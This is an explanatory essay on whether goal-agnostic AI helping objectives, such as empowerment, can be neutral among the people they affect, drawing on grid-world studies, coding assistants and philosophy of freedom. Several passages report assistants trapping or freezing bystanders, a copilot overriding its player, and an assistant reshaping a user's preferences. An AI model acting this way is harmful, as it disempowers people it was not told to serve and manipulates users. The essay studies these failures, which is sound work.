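# Can an AI objective that ignores people's goals be neutral among the people it affects?

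## What goal-agnostic helping objectives are and what neutrality would mean

A goal-agnostic objective directs an AI system to help people, or avoid harming them, without inferring their goals. The more familiar kind of assistant estimates what a person wants and tries to bring it about, whereas a goal-agnostic one tries to increase what the person could do, or at least not reduce it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who has to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move the objects and let the person walk wherever they were going. The paper proposes training assistants to give the second kind of help.

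A goal-agnostic objective looks neutral because it does not favor one goal, such as painting, over another, such as sleeping. It could still favor one person over another, which matters because assistants often act in places that several people share.

Researchers usually describe these situations as a Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including where everyone is standing and which doors are open. An action is something an agent can do in a state, and a transition function gives the probability of each state that could follow. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or sets the odds of each action, in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the usual task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. When a machine helps a person, each follows a policy, and the next state depends on what both do. The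 machine's task is difficult because the reward function is the person's and the machine has no direct access to it.

### Why designers avoid inferring goals

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes what a person does and works backwards to a reward function that would explain it. Behaviour alone cannot determine which reward function is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a "planner", meaning whatever turns wants into conduct, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner could be one that produces that policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this, because the simplest explanations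 include absurd ones, such as a person who wants nothing and merely happens to act this way. Every sensible account of a person also has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which the person has the opposite goals and is systematically bad at pursuing them. To exclude that counterpart, a designer has to add assumptions about what people want, or how they err, that no observation can supply.

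Assuming that the person is close to rational reduces the number of reward functions that fit their behaviour, but still leaves more than one. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that behaviour then fixes the reward only up to a "potential", a quantity attached to each state whose contributions cancel out over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the result and points out that richer data do not remove the ambiguity. This matters for assistance because the cancelling depends on how the world responds to actions, so two reward functions that fit a person equally well today can lead to different recommendations once an assistant has changed the world around them. Goal inference can still work on well-specified problems, as Armstrong and Mindermann accept.

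Goals also change, and an assistant can change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the example of Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some anyway. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her health worries works better than nagging, and Alice would end up content with a diet that would have horrified her earlier self. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person's preferences should count. Each either rewarded the system for influence that people may not want or was so cautious that in many settings the only optimal course was to do nothing. An objective that counts Alice's options doesn't require choosing between her earlier and later preferences.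 It also doesn't protect those preferences from influence, since a change in what she wants need not change the number of things she can do.

An assistant that infers goals can also guess wrong. Du and colleagues built a grid in which a simulated person heads for a goal square and an assistant can move blocks that are too heavy for the person. In one set of trials, four blocks hemmed the person in at the centre. When the assistant chose between two candidate goals, one of them correct, the person always reached the goal, in 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55 percent when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50 percent when every square was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the true goal and the person stopped beside it. The person then had nothing useful to do, so the assistant got no further evidence about the goal. An assistant that instead increased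 the person's control over the grid succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps. So goal inference works better when the list of goals is short and correct, and the case for going without it depends on how often the list is too long or omits the true goal.

With current language-model agents it fails often enough to matter. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four software harnesses, with 20,160 runs in all, on tasks whose instructions they had partly removed or blurred. When the goal was ambiguous or missing, the completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions. Wrong guesses account for only part of that drop, because some agents stopped to ask a question that nobody answered. People leave goals unclear because they omit what seems obvious to them (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 2026).

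An assistant that is unsure what a person wants can ask, but asking interrupts them. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried a different approach for coding assistants, which tend to write long blocks of code that solve a different problem from the one the programmer has in mind. They trained a model to complete only the predictable part of a program and stop when the next step becomes hard to predict, leaving that decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred it to a strong baseline, although it made 38 percent fewer suggestions. The study measured the benefit to the programmer but not the effect on anyone else whose work depended on the same code.

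### Four families of objective

Objectives based on empowerment measure how much a person's actions can affect what happens later. Of two people locked in separate rooms, the one with a key is more empowered, whether or not she uses it. An assistant with this objective acts to increase the person's empowerment, which researchers express as an amount of information.

Reachability is how easily one state of the world can be reached from another, so it concerns the world more than any person in it. Objectives based on reachability penalise a system for cutting off states that were available before. The standard example is an irreversible change, such as smashing a vase.

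An agent's attainable utility for a goal is how well it could achieve that goal if it pursued it from now on. A designer picks a range of goals, which need not be anybody's, and penalises the AI system for actions that change how well an agent, normally the system itself, could achieve them. The designer hopes that a system that avoids changing its own ability to achieve goals will also avoid changing people's.

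The newest family of objectives is defined over a whole population. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) scored each person on the range of possible goals they could attain, combined the scores into one number that falls when power is unequal, and set the AI system to increase that number over time. The system forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, but it needs a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal.

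### Neutral between what, and in what sense

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's votes or welfare into one decision, distinguishes neutrality among voters from neutrality between alternatives. In 1952 Kenneth May showed that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two alternatives that meets a handful of conditions. Two of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes them, are anonymity and neutrality. A rule is anonymous if shuffling the votes among the voters never changes the decision. It is neutral if reversing every vote reverses the decision, so that the rule favours neither alternative. A rule can meet either condition without meeting the other. A dictatorship, in which one fixed person's vote decides, treats the alternatives equally but ignores every other voter. A rule that requires two thirds of the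 votes for a change treats the voters alike but favours the status quo.

An assistant's objective is neutral among goals if it does not favour people with one kind of goal over people with another, and neutral among people if it does not favour one affected person over another. Heitzig and Potham state these as separate axioms, one about the goals that go into a person's score and one about the people whose scores go into the total.

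An assistant that maximises a single user's options has the structure of the dictatorship. Even if it assumes nothing about what the user wants, it gives no weight to a bystander, a person it affects without being meant to help. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, gave the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps a manager's options open by reserving scarce meeting rooms that the rest of the team needs. They then trained assistants in small simulated grids to raise a user's empowerment without information about anyone's goals. Compared with an assistant acting at random, these assistants reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 percent of the layouts, depending on what they were able to do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49 to 96 percent. Ignoring goals therefore did not prevent the harm, but it was not the cause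 either, and among the more capable assistants, those that ignored goals did harm in fewer layouts.

An objective that treats all goals evenly can still favor some people over others. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proved that raising a person's empowerment puts a lower bound on how well that person does on average, provided, among other things, that the possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world. People's actual wants are not spread evenly. The designer also defines the set of states, and a person whose concerns the designer represents in little detail gets fewer options from it.

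Neutrality is also ambiguous because a rule can treat people equally and still affect them very unequally. This ambiguity is familiar from the long dispute over whether the state should be neutral among rival ideas of the good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* surveys. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguished the intention behind a policy, the help or hindrance the policy gives, and its effects. If legislators established the majority's church purely to strengthen public order, with no view about whether its teaching is true, most people would still call the result non-neutral. Effects are equal or unequal only "relative to an appropriate baseline".

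An assistant's objective treats two people equally if swapping their names would not change how the assistant ranks its plans. Anyone with access to the objective can check this. The objective affects them equally if they end up with equal gains or losses, which depends on predictions and on their starting circumstances. For example, an objective that counts each room a person can enter as one, whoever the person is, treats people equally. But if one person has a bad knee and the other does not, the assistant may give all its help to whichever of them is easier to help.

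An AI does not become neutral by standing back. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, which concerns political opinions in language models, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argued that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. They concluded that full neutrality is impossible but, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that a system can be more or less neutral.

### Three plans for a shared house

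Suppose an assistant controls the doors and furniture in a house where Ana and Ben live. It can carry out one of three plans, and it has no information about what either of them wants to do in any room.

| | Rooms Ana can reach | Rooms Ben can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Plan 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Plan 3 | 3 | 3 |

The objective "give people more options" does not determine which of these plans is best, because between any two of them, one gives Ana more rooms and the other gives Ben more. Moving from plan 3 to plan 2 gives Ana six more rooms and takes one from Ben. Moving from plan 2 to plan 1 gives Ana another seven but leaves Ben with only one room, so he has no choice. An assistant working only for Ana would pick plan 1, and one working only for Ben would pick plan 3. For an assistant to serve both, someone has to decide how much of Ben's access a given amount of Ana's is worth,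 and each plan ranks first under some defensible rule.

Knowing their goals might resolve the conflict. If Ben wants only to cook, and plan 1 leaves him only the kitchen, nobody loses anything they care about. A goal-agnostic assistant can't use their goals this way, so it faces conflicts over options that a well-informed assistant would never have to settle.

### The choices behind every measure

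The designer must make seven choices before an objective of this kind can rank the three plans. The table lists these choices for the house and for the main experiment by Yang and colleagues.

| Choice | In the shared house | In Yang and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is counted | Ana, Ben, or both; perhaps their guests | The user; the bystander's loss is measured only afterwards |
| What is one option | A room, a route to it, or a use for it | A future state of the grid |
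| Whose behaviour is assumed, and how | Whether Ana holds a door open for Ben | For the user's score, a bystander who moves at random |
| From what baseline | The house as it stands, or as it would be without the assistant | An assistant that acts at random |
| Over what horizon | The next minute or the next year | Three time steps |
| In what unit | Rooms, or proportional gains | Information that actions carry about later states |
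| By what aggregation rule | Adding the rooms up, or looking first to whoever has fewest | None; equal weights in a later variant |

Changing the baseline can turn a benefit into a harm, even when the numbers in the two plans stay the same. If the house is already laid out as in plan 2, switching to plan 1 takes a room away from Ben. If it is laid out as in plan 1, switching to plan 2 gives him one, and Ana has the complaint.

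Technical assumptions about how people behave can decide how an assistant treats them. Yang and colleagues gave some of their assistants the power to freeze the bystander in place, and those that maximised the user's empowerment had little incentive to use it. They attributed this to an assumption that was not made for the bystander's protection: the calculation already allowed for the bystander moving at random, so freezing the bystander gained the user little.

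The aggregation rule is the one choice that better modelling cannot settle. When Yang and colleagues added the bystander's score to the user's, they weighted the two equally and remarked that there was "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

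## Empowering one person while another is present

An assistant that raises a user's empowerment needs a measure of how empowered the user is in each state, and that measure comes from research on animals and robots. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a quantity that any creature could usefully increase, whatever its body or surroundings. Their examples included money, rank among chimpanzees, and mobility in the board game Othello, which is the number of moves open to a player. Each of these lets its owner do more. Rank and mobility are also competitive, since one chimpanzee rises past another and a good Othello move can leave the opponent with fewer replies. The resulting measure describes one agent at a time, and other agents enter it only as part of the surroundings.

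### Measuring control in bits

Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the message sent, and its sensor readings some steps later are the message received. The agent has a lot of control if the readings always reveal which actions it took, and none if they are the same whatever it does.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a sequence of actions A and a later sensor state S, it is

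I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes the actions a, p(s | a) is the probability that s follows them, and p(s) is the probability of s overall. The sum runs over every pair of a and s. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any choice of p(a) can produce, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

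Suppose a person can bring about any one of k outcomes with certainty and picks each equally often. Each outcome has probability 1 given the action that produces it and probability 1/k overall, so the ratio inside the logarithm is always k and the mutual information is log₂ k bits. Picking the outcomes with any other probabilities would not give more. In the shared house, Ana's 16 rooms under plan 1 give her 4 bits, and Ben's single room gives him 0. Doubling the number of rooms always adds one bit, whether from two to four or from eight to sixteen.

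Empowerment differs from a count of possible outcomes when actions are unreliable. A woman in a locked room with a working key can choose to stay or leave, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment. If the lock sticks half the time, both outcomes are still possible, but finding her inside no longer shows whether she tried to leave, so her empowerment falls to about 0.32 bits.

Several actions with the same result count as one. In a second paper from 2005, *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues considered turning a page with the left hand or the right. These count as the same action if the sensor records only which page is showing, but as different actions if it also records the feel of the moving hand.

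They had run into the same issue with a box on an open grid. Over five steps, an agent on an empty grid can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. When they added a box that the agent could push and a sensor that recorded the box's position, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions. Without that sensor, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could do the same things.

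### What people could do and what they actually do

Empowerment in this sense depends only on what the agent could do. As Salge, Glackin and Polani explained in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013), the action probabilities that maximise the mutual information need not match how the agent behaves. The woman with the good key therefore has 1 bit of empowerment even if she never leaves the room.

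An assistant that learns from observation sees only what people do, so it has little evidence about actions they never take. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) therefore dropped the maximum and calculated the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. They called the result effective empowerment and trained the assistant to increase its sum over time:

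effective empowerment = expected sum over t of γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

In this formula, aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the current state, and s⁺ is a state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to the distant future.

This change affects who benefits. If the woman never uses her key, her effective empowerment is zero, because an action that is certain in advance carries no information. If she leaves half the time, it is 1 bit. Two people with identical rooms and keys can therefore have different scores if one has more regular habits. Myers and colleagues saw this dependence on behaviour as an advantage, since it directs help towards states the person tends to visit. But it also makes the measure less even between people, because an assistant may gain a lot by opening a door for someone restless and nothing by opening it for someone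 who would never go through.

### Using empowerment to assist

Designers of computer games had already tried empowerment for companion characters when Du and colleagues proposed it as a general objective for assistants in 2020. They added it to whatever other reward the assistant had:

R = R_original + c × E_human

The constant c sets how much the person's empowerment matters. In one example, a robot controls four doors. One door is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the right two.

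Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so Du and colleagues used a rough proxy in their user study. The program simulates ten random continuations from the current state and measures how widely the final positions vary. They tested this with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot could alter the player's commands but was not given the flags' location. Players landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent of the time with one that also received the empowerment bonus. They rated parts of the task as easier with the bonus, but their ratings of how much control they felt they had did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The copilot steadied and slowed the craft, but somewhat reduced the player's control of the side thrusters.

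The bonus helped only in small amounts. When Du and colleagues set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, and in some games it prevented landing. The objective favors hovering because a craft in the air can still reach many positions, while one on the ground cannot. The same conflict arises with any goal that people can reach only by giving up options, such as a goal inside a tunnel. The copilot that worked also received a separate reward for landing in the right place, so most of its objective was not goal-agnostic.

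In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) had a helper maximise the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach within a set number of steps. This measure leaves out actions, and a helper can estimate it by watching, but Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator. Where counting was impractical, Franzmeyer and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how spread out the leader's possible future states are. Entropy also rises when chance moves the leader around, whereas empowerment subtracts this randomness. A person jostled in random directions by a crowd has high entropy but little control.

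Franzmeyer and colleagues found that the same objective could lead a helper to assist or obstruct the leader, depending on the horizon. In one grid, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that kept a door open. In another, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor and the helper only had to keep out of the way. With a long horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper behaved correctly in both grids. With a short horizon, it blocked the entrance to the corridor, because a dead end offers the leader few moves. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method at horizons of one, three and twelve steps, and none of the three produced the right behaviour in both grids.

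In another of their experiments, a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from pursuers, and did so better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attributed this to the steadier feedback from their measure, since a helper trained on the leader's reward learns something only when a pursuer makes a catch. The pursuers earned their rewards by catching the leader, so the help reduced those rewards, and the helpers' objective gave that loss no weight. Few people would object to this in a game of tag, but the objective would also have ignored losses to anyone else who got in the leader's way.

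Du and colleagues' method also did poorly in more complicated settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues reused the grid in which an assistant moves blocks for a trapped person, and raised the number of blocks from two to as many as ten. On the harder versions, Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues instead trained neural networks to estimate effective empowerment from experience. They also tested their assistant in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human play. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points on average with their assistant, 69 with one acting at random, 39 with one that inferred the partner's reward, and 5 with one using Du and colleagues' method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the advantage over random actions was much smaller, with scores of 8.4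 and 6.0.

Besides evenly spread rewards, the same paper's lower bound on a person's average reward requires every state to be reachable and γ to be close enough to 1. It has the form

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones and e is the constant 2.718. The average covers all the rewards a person might have had, or a population of people with different rewards, so it can rise while some of those people do worse. An assistant that keeps everyone out of tunnels is compatible with the theorem, even though it fails everyone whose goal is inside one.

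### Leaving decisions to the programmer

Language-model coding assistants are the most practical use of the idea so far. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that people exert little influence when they type something predictable. A programmer filling in boilerplate has low effective empowerment because the existing code almost determines what comes next. Their assistant therefore writes only the predictable part.

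For training, they took finished programs, cut each at a random point, and used a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation was. The assistant then learned to produce the longest piece of the original text for which

−log p(continuation | text so far) < η

The assistant stops when the surprise exceeds the threshold η. The unpredictability of the programmer's next word is an upper limit on that word's effective empowerment, so predictable text has low empowerment. Unpredictable text can also have low empowerment. For example, an unusual variable name is hard to guess but may make no difference to the program.

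The method needs no ratings from people. The training set was 4,138 programming problems with solutions written by another language model, which also played the programmer in simulated tests. On 554 competition problems, assistants trained this way raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 percent over a baseline trained on continuations without the stopping rule.

The baseline in the human study was an untrained version of the same model, limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2 percent of the baseline's, and they deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted (9.6 per suggestion, compared with 12.9). They judged the trained assistant more relevant 61 percent of the time, but with only 18 people that could easily be chance. Its suggestions were also about half as long, so some of their overall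 preference for it may come from brevity. The study cannot separate that effect from the benefit of stopping at the right place.

The method may also favour some programmers over others. It uses a language model to estimate what is predictable, so someone who writes in a common style should get longer completions than someone whose style is rare in the model's training data. The study was too small to test this.

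### Adding a bystander

Each of these systems had only one person or agent to help. Myers and colleagues wrote that practitioners must choose carefully whose empowerment to maximise, because power has been distributed unequally in the past. They added that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a tool for handicapping political opponents. An assistant can also take power from someone without this reversal.

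*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), later retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, puts a bystander in the grid with the user. Each person earns an independent reward for reaching a goal square, and two people can occupy the same one, so neither has to lose for the other to win. Only the assistant can move boxes. The simulated people follow fixed plans that take the shortest path to their goals, and the assistant learns by trial and error over 50-step episodes.

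Yang and colleagues defined disempowerment by comparison with a reference assistant, which in their experiments chose its actions at random. Let J(π) be the total empowerment, discounted over time, that the bystander has when the assistant follows policy π. The bystander's loss is

D = J(π_reference) − J(π_assistant)

and the assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. The definition requires no intent to harm and makes no reference to the bystander's goal.

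Their theorem gives a condition under which this must happen. It concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with something else the assistant could have done in the same state. Suppose each such action costs the bystander at least δ, and the assistant takes them η more times than the reference assistant would. Suppose also that everything else the assistant does differently benefits the bystander by at most ε. Then

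D ≥ ηδ − ε

so the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever ηδ is larger than ε. For example, if the assistant makes three extra trades that each cost the bystander half a bit, and its other actions give back at most one bit, the bystander loses at least half a bit. One special case is a bottleneck. If closing a passage shrinks the set of places the bystander can reach, lowers the bystander's empowerment and raises the user's, then closing it is a trade of this kind.

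The proof is mostly routine, and most of the conclusion comes from the assumptions. The size of the user's gain doesn't appear in the inequality; the gain matters only because it gives the assistant a reason to make the trade. An assistant will therefore accept a large loss for the bystander in return for a tiny gain for the user. How often such trades arise depends on the environment and has to be studied by experiment.

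### How often bystanders lost out

In the first version of the study, Yang and colleagues designed four grids by hand. In one, the user starts in a corner behind a box, and the bystander has to leave through a narrow hallway. The assistant pushed the box into the hallway, which freed the user but shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back out, but it never did. This happened whether the assistant maximised an estimate of empowerment, Du and colleagues' proxy, or either of two measures from Franzmeyer and colleagues. When Yang and colleagues moved the goals around in this grid, the assistant that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box in.

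That rate describes a grid built around a bottleneck. A broader test used 400 generated layouts of 5 by 5 squares, divided among four conditions. In two conditions, the assistant has a body and moves boxes next to it. It can push and pull them in one condition, and only push them in the other. In the remaining two conditions, the assistant has no body and can move any box on the grid, and in one of these it can also freeze the bystander for a few steps. The test compared assistants that maximised the user's empowerment with assistants that pursued the user's goal. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under the random assistant.

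| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Moves boxes next to it (two conditions) | 43 and 56 | 49 and 61 |
| Moves any box | 31 | 58 |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

The assistants that pursued the user's goal did more harm in every condition. The difference was five or six percentage points when the assistant had to walk around the grid, and 69 points when it could freeze people. Yang and colleagues told these assistants the user's goal, so the results show how goal-directed assistance performs without the errors that lead designers to avoid inferring goals.

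Both kinds of assistant harm the bystander because their objectives give the bystander no weight. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective prevented most of the harm, but the user benefited less. Some bystanders may even have been safer with an assistant that didn't know the user's goal, because an assistant that increases someone's general freedom of movement has less reason to clear one particular path regardless of the harm to others.

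The assistant harmed the bystander in four ways. One was putting a box on the bystander's goal, which happened in some layouts. Another, in other layouts, was moving a box into a passage, which left the bystander with fewer ways through, as in the hallway.

The assistant could also harm a bystander by doing nothing for them. If boxes trap a bystander, an assistant acting at random will sometimes knock one loose by accident, while an assistant busy with the user leaves the bystander trapped. This counts as disempowerment only because the comparison is with random actions. It wouldn't count if the comparison were with an assistant that stands still.

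Freezing was the most direct form of harm. The people in these grids cannot walk through each other, so an assistant trying to get the user to a particular square has an incentive to hold the bystander still. Assistants that maximised empowerment had little incentive to do so across the generated layouts. But in one hand-designed grid, such an assistant froze the bystander more often as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose too. So the objective does not rule out freezing, and the low rate of freezing in the generated layouts depends on the layout and on how the program estimates empowerment.

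### Choices inside the estimate

Yang and colleagues' program estimates a person's empowerment by trying each action the person could take first. For each one, it simulates three steps, with everyone moving at random after that first action, and records only the person's final square. The score is the mutual information between the first action and the final square.

This estimate can be far from what the person could achieve by planning. Someone in a long corridor who has to step left or right three times can choose among four final positions, so by the original definition their empowerment is 2 bits. The program's estimate treats only the first step as a choice and the later steps as random. The person's position reveals 1 bit about the first step immediately afterward, half a bit after one random step, and about 0.31 bits after two. The estimate mostly rewards control over the next moment,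 so someone who needs a long sequence of deliberate moves gets little credit for being able to make it.

From the centre of an empty 5 by 5 grid, a person can reach every square except the corners in three steps. In a house or a hospital, the same horizon would not extend to a door at the end of a corridor, so an assistant could lock that door without lowering anyone's score.

Yang and colleagues' measure records only a person's final square, so it leaves out everything else the person might control. A bystander who could turn on a light or call for help would score no higher for it. Du and colleagues' calculation for their grid included the positions of the blocks as well as the person. Yang and colleagues' measure also weights every square equally. A box on the bystander's goal is a small loss of empowerment because it removes only one reachable square, but that is the only square where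 the bystander earns a reward. The percentages in the table therefore count some trivial losses as harm and could miss serious ones.

The assumption of random movement is furthest from how the simulated people behave, since they head straight for their goals. Yang and colleagues chose it because the assistant doesn't know how the user will act, and they described the result as a lower bound on effective empowerment. It isn't a lower bound for everyone, because a person who always takes the same step has an effective empowerment of zero, and the estimate for that person can be well above zero. The assumption has one advantage for fairness over effective empowerment, which is that it gives people in the same position the same score whatever their habits.

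The experiment shows that this kind of harm can arise without competing goals, and that it arises in many layouts of a certain type. It can't show how common the harm would be elsewhere, because the program that generates the layouts builds in the conditions for it. The program looks for a starting square with few exits, puts the user there, and closes the exits with boxes. It places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path and discards any layout in which the bystander cannot reach the goal. So in every episode the user starts with a lot to gain from moving boxes, which could then block the bystander's clear route. An assistant would have less reason to move anything in an open room where the user can already go anywhere.

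The people in the grids are also unusually helpless. A bystander shut in by a box cannot push it aside, ask the assistant to move it, or complain to the user. In a real home, any of these might undo the harm within seconds. These remedies would help less if the person were a patient who cannot get out of bed, or someone left without a meeting room by a scheduling system that didn't tell them.

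## What counts as one option

Comparing option sets requires first deciding which outcomes to treat as different. Economists and philosophers met this problem when they tried to measure freedom by ranking option sets, which they usually call opportunity sets or menus, without considering the chooser's preferences.

People often compare how free different people are. In 1958 the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought there were good reasons to call the average Swede a good deal freer than the average citizen of Spain or Albania (European Liberal Forum, *Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin*, 2023). To support such a claim with a measure, someone has to add up everything a person can do, and the simplest way is to count.

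### Three axioms that leave only counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked which rankings of option sets are consistent with a few plausible axioms. They used three:

1. Any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom.
2. A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. If an option x is in neither A nor B, then A offers at least as much freedom as B exactly when A with x added offers at least as much as B with x added.

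They also assumed that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. In the only ranking that meets all these conditions, a set with more options offers more freedom, and sets of the same size offer the same amount.

The proof builds large sets out of small ones. For any four different options a, b, c and d, axiom 1 makes {a} and {c} equal, so adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {b, c}. In the same way, {b} and {d} are equal, and adding c to both makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. So {a, b} is equal to {c, d}, although they have no option in common. The same steps work for sets of any size. By axiom 2, {a, b} is better than {a}, and adding c to both makes {a, b, c} better than {a, c}. Since all sets of two are equal, and so are all sets of three, any set of three is better than any set of two. The same holds for each larger size.

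Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle" and did not present this result as support for it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, loosened the axioms one at a time to find out which one is responsible for the result. If two options need only be at least as good as one, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all sets are equal. If adding the same option to two sets can turn a difference into a tie but never reverse it, the possible rankings count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. In every case only the size of the set matters. Foster concluded that axiom 1 is the key assumption, because it rules out any difference in quality between options.

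Such a limit would change the ranking of the plans for the shared house. With a limit of three, Ana counts as having three rooms under every plan, while Ben has one, two or three. Plan 3 is then best for Ben and no worse for Ana, so nobody has to weigh one of them against the other. But the conflict disappears only because the designer has decided that Ana's fourth to sixteenth rooms are worth nothing to her.

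### Near-identical options

The standard objection to counting options, which Pattanaik and Xu raised themselves, is that some options hardly differ. A traveller who can take a blue car or a train seems to have more freedom than one who can take a blue car or a red car. But axiom 1 implies that a train alone and a red car alone offer equal freedom, and axiom 3 implies that they remain equal when a blue car is added to each. Axiom 3 fails here because a blue car adds much less freedom to a red car than to a train.

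An easy fix is to treat the two cars as one option, but the designer then needs a rule for when to merge options. Basteck and Lojkine (2025) proposed one in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*. Two outcomes count as the same for a person if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she could have. This works well for differences that concern only other people, such as which coat a stranger receives. But it merges the cars only if nobody could care about colour, and it requires a list of the preferences people could have.

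In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the political philosopher Ian Carter tried to avoid using preferences by measuring freedom as the extent of the physical changes a person can make to the world. He expected this to deal with near-duplicate options. Garnett's *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* recounts Carter's example of a shop with 21 brands of washing powder. Its customers need not have three times the freedom of customers with seven brands, because the first brand lets them wash their clothes and each additional one adds little more than the ability to take a different box off the shelf.

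Matthew Kramer pointed out that this conflicts with another part of Carter's theory. Carter counted combinations of actions that a person could perform together, so washing clothes is counted once with each brand. Carter accepted that his formula was at fault. Garnett added a problem that a better formula would not fix. One restaurant offers fifty varieties of wine and another offers fifty merlots. Drinking any of these wines has much the same physical effects, so a physical measure misses most of the difference between the two lists.

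### Freedom and what people value

Charles Taylor (1979), in *What's wrong with negative liberty*, argued that counting options could give absurd results even without near-duplicates. He compared Britain with Albania, which had far fewer traffic lights but whose communist government had abolished religion. Only a minority of Londoners practised a religion in public, mostly once a week, while traffic lights stopped nearly everyone every day. A count of restricted actions might therefore make Albania the freer country. Taylor concluded that people call Britain freer because they judge worship to be more significant than crossing a junction without waiting. He thought no measure of freedom could do without such judgements.

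One reply is to count combinations of actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), Carter held that a law backed by punishment leaves each forbidden act possible but removes combinations that include it. An Albanian could still pray on Monday, but could not both pray on Monday and count on spending Tuesday at home. A red light removes only combinations that involve crossing in the next minute, so a police state probably removes far more combinations than traffic lights do. This gives the right answer about Albania, but for a reason that has little to do with religion. A government that banned one short weekly ritual and enforced the ban with small fines would remove few combinations, however much the ritual mattered to believers.

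The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting ignores how good the options are. Someone choosing among three options she regards as bad, awful and gruesome has as many options as someone choosing among three she regards as good. Garnett quotes Sen as calling it "absurd to dissociate the extent of our freedom from our preferences". The objection also applies to axiom 1, since a person whose only option is terrible seems worse off than one whose only option is excellent.

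Garnett, following Carter, replied that Sen had confused how much freedom people have with how valuable it is. Someone whose apples are better than her neighbour's does not therefore have more apples. Tying freedom to what people actually want is also dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if being free meant being able to do what one wants, people could become freer by wanting less, and a contented slave would be perfectly free. An assistant whose objective was to increase freedom in this sense could do so by persuading Ben to like his one room.

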